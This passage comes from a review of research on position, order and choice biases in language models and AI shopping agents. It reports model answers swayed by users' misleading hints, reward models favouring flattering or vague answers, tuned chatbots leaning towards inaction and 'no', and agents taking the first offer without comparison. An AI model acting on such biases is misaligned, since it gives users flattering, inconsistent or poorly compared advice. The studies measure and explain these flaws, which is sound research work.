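This intervention disrupted whole layers and also reduced recall of the rest of the list, so some of the effect could have come from general damage. However, disrupting attention to other positions impaired recall only near those positions, which supports a special role for the first token.

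The researchers also replaced the nouns with random symbols and asked the models to fill in missing parts of the sequence. Training on gaps from both the whole list and its end again produced a U-shape in the GPT-2 models, but a much weaker one in Llama, the largest of the three models.

These experiments show that primacy and recency can arise without human choices in the training data. But the same GPT-2 design showed one, the other or both depending on the task, so the design alone does not determine the result. Ordinary text may place a similar mix of demands on a model. The latest sentence usually matters most for predicting the next word, but a name introduced in the first paragraph may matter at any later point. A model could learn a U-shaped bias from such text even if the text recorded no biased human choices. That bias would come from the training data, but it would not be inherited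 in the sense used here.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, set out to exclude human influence with a model that has no attention. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary of its input and updates it with each new item. Morita trained one to read a list of 64, 128 or 256 random integers and then judge whether each test integer had appeared in the list. It was most accurate for integers from the beginning of the list.

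An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was equally accurate for all positions on the same task, so processing items in order is not enough to produce primacy. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network may have shown primacy because free recall requires the model to produce a whole list and to start somewhere. Morita also tested a standard attention model, but it made no errors, so the task could not reveal any effect of position.

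### Removing attention or the causal mask

Mamba is a newer state-space design in which the rate of forgetting depends on the input. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained Mamba language models lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then had them complete one of the statements. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list, so a model without attention can also lose information in the middle.

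They traced the primacy effect to a few channels, the components of the running summary, that retained early information for a long time. When they blocked these channels in three layers during the first statement, recall of that statement fell sharply. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. The recency effect occurs because older information fades with every update. Inserting random words before the question reduced accuracy, especially for the latest statements.

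This widens the possible explanation from attention to sequence processing more generally. But these two models, unlike Morita's, had learned from human text, so the experiment does not rule out the text as a contributor. Airlangga and colleagues also found that content had an effect, with a deeper drop in the middle when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied.

Diffusion language models allow the opposite test, because they keep attention but have no causal mask. They learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, and each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave two such models, LLaDA and Dream, prompts with 50 solved examples. Ten illustrated the rule needed for the final question, such as choosing the adjective from three words. The other 40 followed a different rule, about numbers.

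Accuracy was highest when the ten useful examples came just before the question, and fell steadily as the researchers moved them further away. Neither model showed strong primacy, as we would expect if the causal mask causes primacy. LLaDA is the better test because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream's developers started from the weights of a model with a causal mask.

When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question to other parts of the prompt, the best place for the useful examples moved with it. The apparent recency bias was therefore an advantage for information near the question. They suspect that the training procedure caused this advantage, because it gives most weight to texts with few blanks, and a model can usually fill those blanks from the neighbouring words.

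One of their results poses a problem for the theories of influence. They measured how strongly small changes to each example affected the answer, and found a U-shape even in the diffusion models, which have no causal mask. Early examples had a large influence on the answer without making it more accurate. Chowdhury used the same kind of measurement, as did Herasimchyk and colleagues, who also checked theirs by blanking out tokens. A U-shaped influence profile is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform better with information at the start.

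### From recall to choice

A recall task tests whether a model can find a correct answer in a known position. Choosing between two identical pairs of headphones is different because the prompt is short, both descriptions are easy to retrieve, and there is no correct answer.

Giving more weight to the first product's description can also hurt that product. If it has a two-star rating, the extra weight should make the model less likely to recommend it. A high price should also count more heavily against it, but Nova Micro often recommended the first product even when it was much more expensive. To explain this result, the theory must also assume that the model treats being first as a reason to choose a product, which the causal mask does not explain.

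The theory also doesn't clearly predict which product should benefit. The earliest tokens in a shopping prompt usually belong to the instructions, so the instructions gain the most from the causal mask. The mask also gives the first product some advantage over the second, but the second is closer to the answer and benefits from recency. Which effect is stronger depends on the model's weights. GPT-4o mini preferred the first product much more strongly than GPT-4o did, and a causal mask alone does not explain this difference.

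The view is more convincing for long lists. An agent that has to find the cheapest suitable laptop among 50 may fail to use a description in the middle and buy a worse laptop from one of the ends. A failure of recall would then look like a preference for certain positions. Replacing the extra laptops with irrelevant text of the same length would help show whether prompt length alone can cause the errors.

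Architecture alone explains much less about anchoring. An untrained network may let an early number strongly influence its answer, but nothing in its design represents 74% as more than 10%, so the design gives no reason for the answer to move towards the number rather than away from it. Once a model has learned what numbers mean, position could still affect how strongly the number pulls the answer. Owusu and colleagues put their slot-machine number at the start of the prompt, and moving it to the middle would test this. The framing effect is even harder to explain by position, because it depends on wording.

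Even for order effects, the position bias a model starts with does not determine how it behaves after training. Claude-1.3 found random codes almost equally well in every position, and Salvatore and colleagues' Llama model recalled nearly the whole list after the same training that gave the GPT-2 models a U-shape. Further training can also reduce an existing bias. Liu and colleagues compared the base model MPT-30B with its instruction-tuned version on the Wikipedia questions. Both had a U-shape, but the gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points in the base model and about 4 in the tuned one.

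## The case that fine-tuning creates or strengthens biases

Instruction tuning reduced MPT-30B's position bias, but other biases seem to grow during fine-tuning. In the clearest cases, a base model shows little or no bias and its fine-tuned version shows a strong one. Both versions have the same architecture and pretraining text, so these alone cannot explain the difference.

### Base models and their tuned versions

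The argument goes back to *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which compared models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families. One test measured the certainty effect. In the neutral prompt, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second prompt, it chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both probabilities are four times as high in the second prompt, and the $4,000 option is worth more on average in both prompts. People tend to choose the $4,000 gamble in the first prompt and the certain $3,000 in the second.

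Another test measured the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. For example, people choosing between a basic phone and a better, more expensive one pick the better phone more often when there is a third phone that costs more than the better one and is not as good. The researchers scored decoys meant to favor the cheaper product separately from those meant to favor the more expensive one. They also tested belief bias, using valid and invalid arguments about real and invented things.

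| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias (valid arguments) | Belief bias (invalid arguments) | Decoy effect (cheaper target) | Decoy effect (expensive target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3 with preference tuning too | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
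| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

On the certainty effect and belief bias, every tuned model scored higher than its base model, and no base model scored above 0.09. Most of these differences were statistically significant, though T5's increase on the certainty effect was not. The decoy results are less consistent. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could not make that choice more common. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy.

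A base model can score low on a bias test without weighing the options well. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. A model that ignores the options' content cannot show a bias that depends on comparing them. The same problem affects tests of belief bias, because a believable conclusion cannot mislead a model that is only guessing whether arguments are valid. Among the three GPT-3 versions, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias.

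The researchers checked whether the base models' low scores came from trouble with the prompt format. They added a few unrelated sample choices to the prompt, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. Scores stayed low for most base models, but base Mistral's score on the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral could therefore show this bias without fine-tuning.

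### Moral advice

*Instructed to Bias* did not give its questions to people, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to both 285 Americans and several models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People also have this tendency, called omission bias, but it was stronger in the models.

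The difference can be large on questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". For everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the researchers asked about both an action and its opposite. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. A model with this bias can give opposite advice about the same situation when the user rewords the question.

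The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Whether fine-tuning produces these biases therefore depends on what developers fine-tune the model to do.

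This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, although it covers only one model family and does not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning. The yes–no bias is also hard to explain as inherited from human data, because people barely showed it.

### Do models copy biased examples?

Fine-tuning could produce a bias by giving the model biased answers to imitate. If the people who write example answers tend to recommend guaranteed gains or inaction, a model trained on those answers may do the same. Itzhak and colleagues suggested in *Instructed to Bias* that the instruction data might contain questions similar to their tests, but they did not search the data for such questions.

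Little direct evidence shows that fine-tuning creates or strengthens choice biases. In the later cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues found that changing the instruction data affected the overall pattern of biases less than changing the base model. Some results suggest that training examples can strengthen a bias even when they don't display it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested how models respond to misleading cues, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a cue. In chat format, the model then switched from correct answers to the suggested ones at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect.

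### What a reward model learns from raters

Preference tuning offers another route, through the second model that learns to predict raters' rankings, known as the reward model. In the standard formula, if two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If raters choose a cautious answer over a bold one 60% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the main model's best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

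(its original probability) × e^(r/β).

Suppose the model originally gave each answer a probability of 50%. When *β* is 1, the cautious answer ends up at 60%, matching the raters. When *β* is 0.1, it reaches 98%. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that raters only mildly prefer.

Reward models can also fail to match raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority view in 39.4% of cases overall, and those of the reward models differed more than half the time when the rewrite added vagueness or jargon.

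The reward models' training data contained some of the same patterns in a milder form. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. To test the link, the researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was worse, which reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The experiment is good evidence that reward models learn superficial cues from their data, but all five cues concern how an answer is written, not which product or gamble it recommends.

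*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured something closer to choice, a bias towards harmless options, at each stage of training in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. With plain-text prompts, the bias did not change during instruction tuning. It rose sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It did not change during the final stage, reinforcement learning.

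A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages but stayed close to the base model throughout. Its preference data compared the work of a stronger and a weaker reasoner, whereas the Instruct model's data compared chat answers. This suggests the content of the preferences mattered more than the training method, although two separately trained models can differ in other ways. The evidence therefore directly supports preference data as a source of one kind of option bias, but not yet of the certainty effect or position bias.

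### Treating everything in the prompt as relevant

Assistants usually do well to assume that users mention things for a reason. If fine-tuning strengthens that assumption, the model may also use details that should not matter. Gupta and colleagues gave the small model Gemma-2-2b a cue in which the user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, then named an option. The model chose that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the cue.

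The researchers traced this behaviour to attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel within each layer. They chose eight heads in each of three models and reset the heads' outputs to their values without the cue. This restored the original answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the cue had changed it, while resetting eight random heads restored it in at most 8%. The same few heads handled four different kinds of cue.

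Fine-tuning does not seem to create this mechanism. When the researchers copied the relevant attention weights from a base model into its tuned version, the tuned model followed cues about as often as before. Most base models also followed cues when given the question as plain text. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change.

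When the base and fine-tuned versions both received plain text, fine-tuning made four of the six models less likely to follow a misleading cue. Only OLMo-2 became more likely to do so, rising from 33% to 43%, and the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. This qualifies the earlier finding that base models respond much less to misleading cues. Format may also explain some of the difference between base Mistral and Mistral-Instruct in *Instructed to Bias*, where the base model received plain text and the instruct model received its chat format.

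When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to the cue by 90%, they removed 75% of the extra errors that wrong cues caused, but also 76% of the improvement from correct cues. This is direct evidence that ordinary assistant training can activate a general tendency to use hints. It is unclear whether the same mechanism makes a model respond to a decoy or favour a product because it comes first.

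### Errors that newer models stopped making

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested models on questions that tempt people to give a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known example of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 often made human-like errors on such tests, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. This suggests that fine-tuning does not simply make models more like people, since that should also have given them more of people's reasoning errors.

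These models differed in more than fine-tuning, and newer ones may have learned the answers to famous puzzles. Still, developers want an assistant to give the correct answers to these puzzles. A choice between a cheap phone and a better one has no correct answer, so training for correctness may remove some biases and leave others.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that partly fits this idea. They tested older, smaller and larger models from four families on questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, and questions about preferences. One preference question has two versions. In the first, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. Most choose the certain money. In the second, they receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance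 of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most now gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made models' answers to preference questions more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their answers to questions about beliefs. On six preference questions, Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten.

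They present this as a conjecture, which their experiment could not test because it included no base models. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The trend does not hold for every preference, since successive OpenAI models have become less loss averse. Belief bias does not fit the division neatly either, because most tuned models in *Instructed to Bias* were more biased than their base models even though the arguments had correct answers.

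### Does fine-tuning make models more human-like?

Larger comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that fine-tuning usually makes models less human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to those responses. Almost every base model predicted people's responses better than its tuned version. The average difference was small (*d* = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models), but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

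The overall fit to human choices cannot show whether fine-tuning removes human biases or exaggerates them, because either change would make a model predict people worse. For example, if half of people choose an option and a model chooses it 99% of the time, the model predicts them badly because its bias is too strong.

Whether the base or the tuned model predicts people better also depends on the kind of decision. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. In games with several rounds, where people bargain, retaliate and build reputations, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The tuned model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model in one-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries.

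Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuned models are better at predicting people when people behave roughly as textbooks recommend. For lotteries, another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes models' attitudes to risk more humanlike, as the certainty-effect scores in *Instructed to Bias* suggest. A better correlation with people's choices does not show which explanation is right.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

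Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Misleading cues had more influence afterwards in 12 of 13 tests, and the increase was statistically significant in 11 of them, even though this training should reward models for ignoring misleading information.

The researchers then swapped attention patterns between the earlier and later versions of two models, changing only six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its influence 61% to 73% of the way from one version's level to the other's. Meta's own tuned version of the same Llama base model was less easily influenced than the Tulu-3 project's version, so the training recipe matters too. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a bias, but not necessarily by the same amount in every model.

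Writing out reasoning before answering is different from having received this training. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, the share of correct answers it abandoned because of a cue fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Reasoning lets a model recalculate a sum, but it helps less with a fact the model is unsure about.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces decision biases. The experiment compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families when bias was measured by its size, regardless of direction. The average difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no real difference.

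Using more reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce bias. Raising the token limit also did not always make a model reason more. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at each of the three limits Kraishan set, which ranged from 1,024 to 8,192. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the comparison turned reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so it provides little evidence about the effect of training. For the other two families, the comparison was between separately trained models.

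Of the six biases, only anchoring appeared reliably in the human direction. All seven models showed a reversed framing effect, whereas Chandramouli and Gernand found an exaggerated human-like framing effect in other models. Kraishan used only five framing scenarios, so the reversal may depend on the particular stories. Kraishan also cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less susceptible to framing than other models, but no less susceptible to the other biases. Current evidence does not support a general claim that reasoning training removes choice heuristics.

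### What it means to say that fine-tuning causes a bias

Fine-tuning may add a tendency that the base model lacks. The harmless-option bias in OLMo 3.1 is a good candidate, because it appeared only with preference tuning and did not develop in the model that received different preference data. Preferences for chat answers may come from human raters, but a bias learned from them is not inherited in the sense used here, because it does not come from a bias in human-written text.

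Fine-tuning may instead expose a latent bias. Cue-following is the best example, since base models already had the relevant attention heads and followed cues in plain text. Base Mistral's certainty effect, which appeared after a few examples of the format, may be another. In these cases fine-tuning changes when the bias appears, but the bias could still come from the pretraining text or the way the model processes a prompt.

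Fine-tuning can also make an existing bias much easier to see by making answers more decisive, without changing which option the model favours. Suppose the certain money and the gamble have equal scores in the neutral prompt, but the certain money scores 0.2 higher than the gamble in the biasing prompt. The probability of choosing the certain money then rises from 50% to 55%, giving a bias score of 0.05. If fine-tuning makes every difference between scores ten times larger, the probability in the biasing prompt becomes 88% and the bias score becomes 0.38.

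Models become more decisive after fine-tuning. In Vo and colleagues' experiment with random choices, Olmo 3 had one dominant answer to 17.8% of questions as a base model and 35.8% after instruction tuning. The share rose to 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. But many of the dominant answers after instruction tuning differed from the base model's favourites, so fine-tuning had changed how the model ranked the options as well as how strongly it preferred some over others.

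Greater decisiveness also cannot explain much of the results in *Instructed to Bias*, because the researchers counted which answer each model chose, not how probable it was. Multiplying every score by the same amount leaves the most probable answer unchanged. Binz and colleagues likewise found that greater decisiveness could not fully explain why tuned models predicted people's responses less well. If it were the only change, each model's most probable answer would have matched those responses as often as before tuning, but it did not.

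## Which position agents choose from

*Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared a chatbot's order effects with human primacy, the tendency to favour items that come first. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo a text and a list of labels, asked which label fitted, then shuffled the labels and asked again. On a task with 42 labels for how two things in a sentence are related, the answer changed for 87.9% of the sentences. On a task about bank customers' requests, it changed for 35.7%. The model tended to pick labels near the top of the list, and did so more on the harder tasks.

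Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had inherited this bias from human-labelled training data. Their experiment could not test that, because it had no human group and only one chatbot. If the suggestion is right, other models trained on human data should also favour early items. In experiments with shopping agents, many do, but some favour later items, and the same model can do either.

### Positions on a page

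Allouah and colleagues arranged the eight products in their mock shop in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges such as "Sponsored" in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. This let them estimate how much each feature adds to a product's score. The scores determine the probability of each choice in the same way that a language model's token scores determine the probability of each token.

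If the products were identical except for position, an agent without position bias would have a 12.5% chance of choosing each place in the top row and a 50% chance of choosing from the bottom row.

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
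| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 chooses from the top left corner far more often than from any other position, while Claude Sonnet 4 chooses from it less often than from anywhere else in the top row.

The same estimates show what a position is worth in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving up a row adds 1.224 to the score, and multiplying the price by λ subtracts 1.623 ln λ. The two cancel when

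λ = e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.13,

so a product in the top row can cost more than twice as much and be equally likely to win. The top row makes up for a price 91% higher with GPT-4.1, but only 17% higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Allouah and colleagues also sent the models the same kind of product data as a plain-text list without a screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first product most, with odds of choosing it 7.5 times those of choosing the last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first (2.9 times), while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third (2.0 times). The bias therefore does not depend on reading images, but the format affects which position the models favour.

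Telling the models not to be influenced by position reduced its effect only a little. The odds advantage of the top row fell from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1, and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also telling them that the user was price sensitive helped more, because price then outweighed position. By the calculation above, the top row was worth a price difference of about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for GPT-4.1, down from roughly 100% for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to a slight preference for the bottom row.

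A model update can also reverse the bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favoured the bottom row. The official release that replaced it favoured the top row, with odds 1.8 times as high, although the products had not changed.

### When the options differ

Agents rarely choose between identical products, so it also matters how often position decides the choice when the products differ. Across all of Buecheler and colleagues' GPT-4o trials, the two products usually differed in price or in a seller's claim, such as "Only a few left in stock." GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of the 14,976 trials.

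That is much less than its nearly constant preference for the first of two identical products. Suppose that position alone decides a share *s* of the trials, and the products' content decides the rest. Each version of the content came first half the time, so

share choosing the first = 0.5 + s/2.

A figure of 56.3% then means that position decided about 13% of the trials. When the seller's claim had little influence, GPT-4o chose the first product about 65% of the time, which implies that position decided about 30% of those trials. Llama-3.1-8B chose it about 97% of the time, which implies 94%, so the products' content hardly mattered.

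Position also affects how much a seller's claim influences an agent's choice. With GPT-4o, the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 25.7% higher price when it appeared on the first card, but only a 13.1% higher price on the second.

Position also affects which tools agents choose. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested how agents pick from a registry, a public directory in which providers describe their own tools. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, saw two listings and had to call one tool. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first about 86% of the time. In a separate exploratory test with two neutral descriptions, other OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the first slot, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time.

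GPT-5.4 nano's preference depended on what the listings contained. It favoured the first slot by 72 points when the listings were identical and by 47 points when they were equivalent but not identical. The gap fell to zero when one tool did not cover the region or language the task required. The model favoured the second slot by 71 points when a tool with promotional language had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as 3 email recipients when the user needed 120.

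Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, so the reversal needs a planned replication. Presenting the limits as separate fields, without the promotional language, reduced it to 20 points. This suggests that a listing's presentation matters as well as its position.

### Separating slots, labels and formats

A model that appears to favour the first option may instead favour its label. In Buecheler and colleagues' prompts, the answer "Left" referred to the first card, so a general tendency to answer "Left" would look like a preference for the first product. In the ChatGPT study, the labels were numbered from the top, so a preference for low numbers would look like primacy.

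Researchers can separate these causes by permutation, which means asking the same question with its parts in different orders. Two products and the labels A and B give four prompts, because either product and either label can come first. Comparing the two product orders separates a preference for a product from a preference for its position.

To see how this separates labels from slots, take two identical products and measure the model's preference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of choosing the first product. If *s* is the effect of the first slot and *l* is the effect of label A, then

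log-odds with A first = s + l

log-odds with B first = s − l.

Suppose the model chooses the first product 88% of the time when its label is A and 50% when its label is B. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so the slot effect *s* and the label effect *l* are both about 1, and half of the apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for the letter A. The calculation assumes that the two effects add. Repeating the test with cards, a plain list and a screenshot would show whether the slot effect depends on the format.

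Shuffling only the products cannot separate a preference for a position from a preference for its label, because the first slot keeps the same label in every prompt. Labels are unlikely to explain all the order effects, though, because in Cherep and colleagues' web shop the agent buys by clicking a button on a product's page, without choosing between answer letters or left and right cards.

### Viewing one page after another

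In that shop, the two products were on separate pages in different browser tabs, so "first" means the one the agent viewed first. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products. GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first rather than second, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely. Neither model responded significantly to ratings or prices in this test.

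Among the other 15 models, only GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout had a significant order effect, and both favoured the first product. But when the two products had the same rating, 13 of the 17 models had a significant order effect, and all of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they viewed second. The count was the same when the prices also matched.

Some models favour the first item in a list but the second of two pages. GPT-4o nearly always picks the first of two identical product cards, but in the web shop, with ratings and prices matched, it was 39.5 points less likely to choose a product that it viewed first. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first product in Allouah and colleagues' text list, but was 23.5 points less likely to choose the product it viewed first in the web shop.

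This resembles a human pattern, since people tend to favour the first options on a printed card and the last ones when an interviewer reads them aloud. Memory partly explains the human pattern, but the agent keeps a written history, so convenience may be a better explanation for its choices. After reading the second page, the agent can buy that product with one click, but it has to go back to the first tab to buy the other. Having the agent choose on a separate checkout page would remove this difference.

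GPT-4.1 Nano may have behaved differently because it bought from the first tab without looking at the second. That would also explain why ratings and prices had so little effect on it. This could be checked against the agents' browsing records, but not from the choice rates alone.

### Accepting the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, measured the effects of list position and order of arrival separately. They built a simulated market where assistant agents order for customers, and other agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals with prices, and pays for one.

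In a test of list position, three identical businesses appeared in different positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. In the condition where choices varied most, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

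Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. If an agent pays before the second offer arrives, the causal mask cannot explain its choice, because the prompt contains only one offer. Perhaps the agent does not wait because its fine-tuning rewarded finishing tasks quickly, or because it learned from text that people accept suitable offers, but this experiment tests neither explanation.

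Bansal and colleagues warn that such agents would reward businesses for fast replies rather than good offers. The harm depends on how bad a first offer an agent will accept, since taking the first of several equally good offers costs the customer nothing. A price test like Buecheler and colleagues' would measure this by gradually raising the first offer's price until the agent waits for another.

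### Larger models and longer reasoning

Some large models show little position bias on questions that have a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. They then subtracted each model's accuracy in its worst position from its accuracy in its best.

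This gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, when it answered directly. It rose to 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the gap was 20.7 points for this model, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. But the gap did not always shrink as models got larger. Qwen3-8B averaged 5.4 points, while the much larger Qwen3-235B averaged 6.6.

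Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the gap. It fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but the prompt left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. Even with this prompt, the gap was often larger in other languages, reaching 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. A model's position bias in English is therefore a poor predictor of its bias in other languages.

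Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, as almost immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. They also kept the answer letters in alphabetical order, so a preference for the letter A would count as position bias.

These results are consistent with the shopping experiments, because position has little effect on questions the model can answer without guessing. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly without guessing. On the rest, it chooses A 55% of the time and each of the other three letters 15%. Its accuracy is then 95.5% when the correct answer is A and 91.5% otherwise, a gap of only 4 points. Choosing between two products with the same rating and price is more like answering a question by guessing.

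Reasoning did not reliably remove order effects from these closer choices. In Cherep and colleagues' shop, every agent wrote out its thinking before each action. With ratings and prices matched, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4 Mini still favoured the product they viewed second, by 17.9 and 15.6 points. Two other reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, showed no significant order effect. The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4. These results may not hold for their successors, since a single update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between rows.

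### Are people less biased?

Cherep and colleagues gave their 50 product pairs to 30 people, each of whom made 50 choices. Listing a product first changed how often people chose it by 4.0 points, which was not statistically significant. This effect was far smaller than the one on GPT-4.1 Nano, but most of the 17 models also had no significant order effect in this condition. People did not take the tests with matched ratings, where the models' order effects were strongest and most consistent.

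The human estimate is also imprecise. People chose the cheaper product 9.4 points more often, but even a difference of that size was not significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate order effect. Cherep and colleagues cite research in which people choosing between two items favoured the first by around 30%, and other studies in which people favoured the most recent option.

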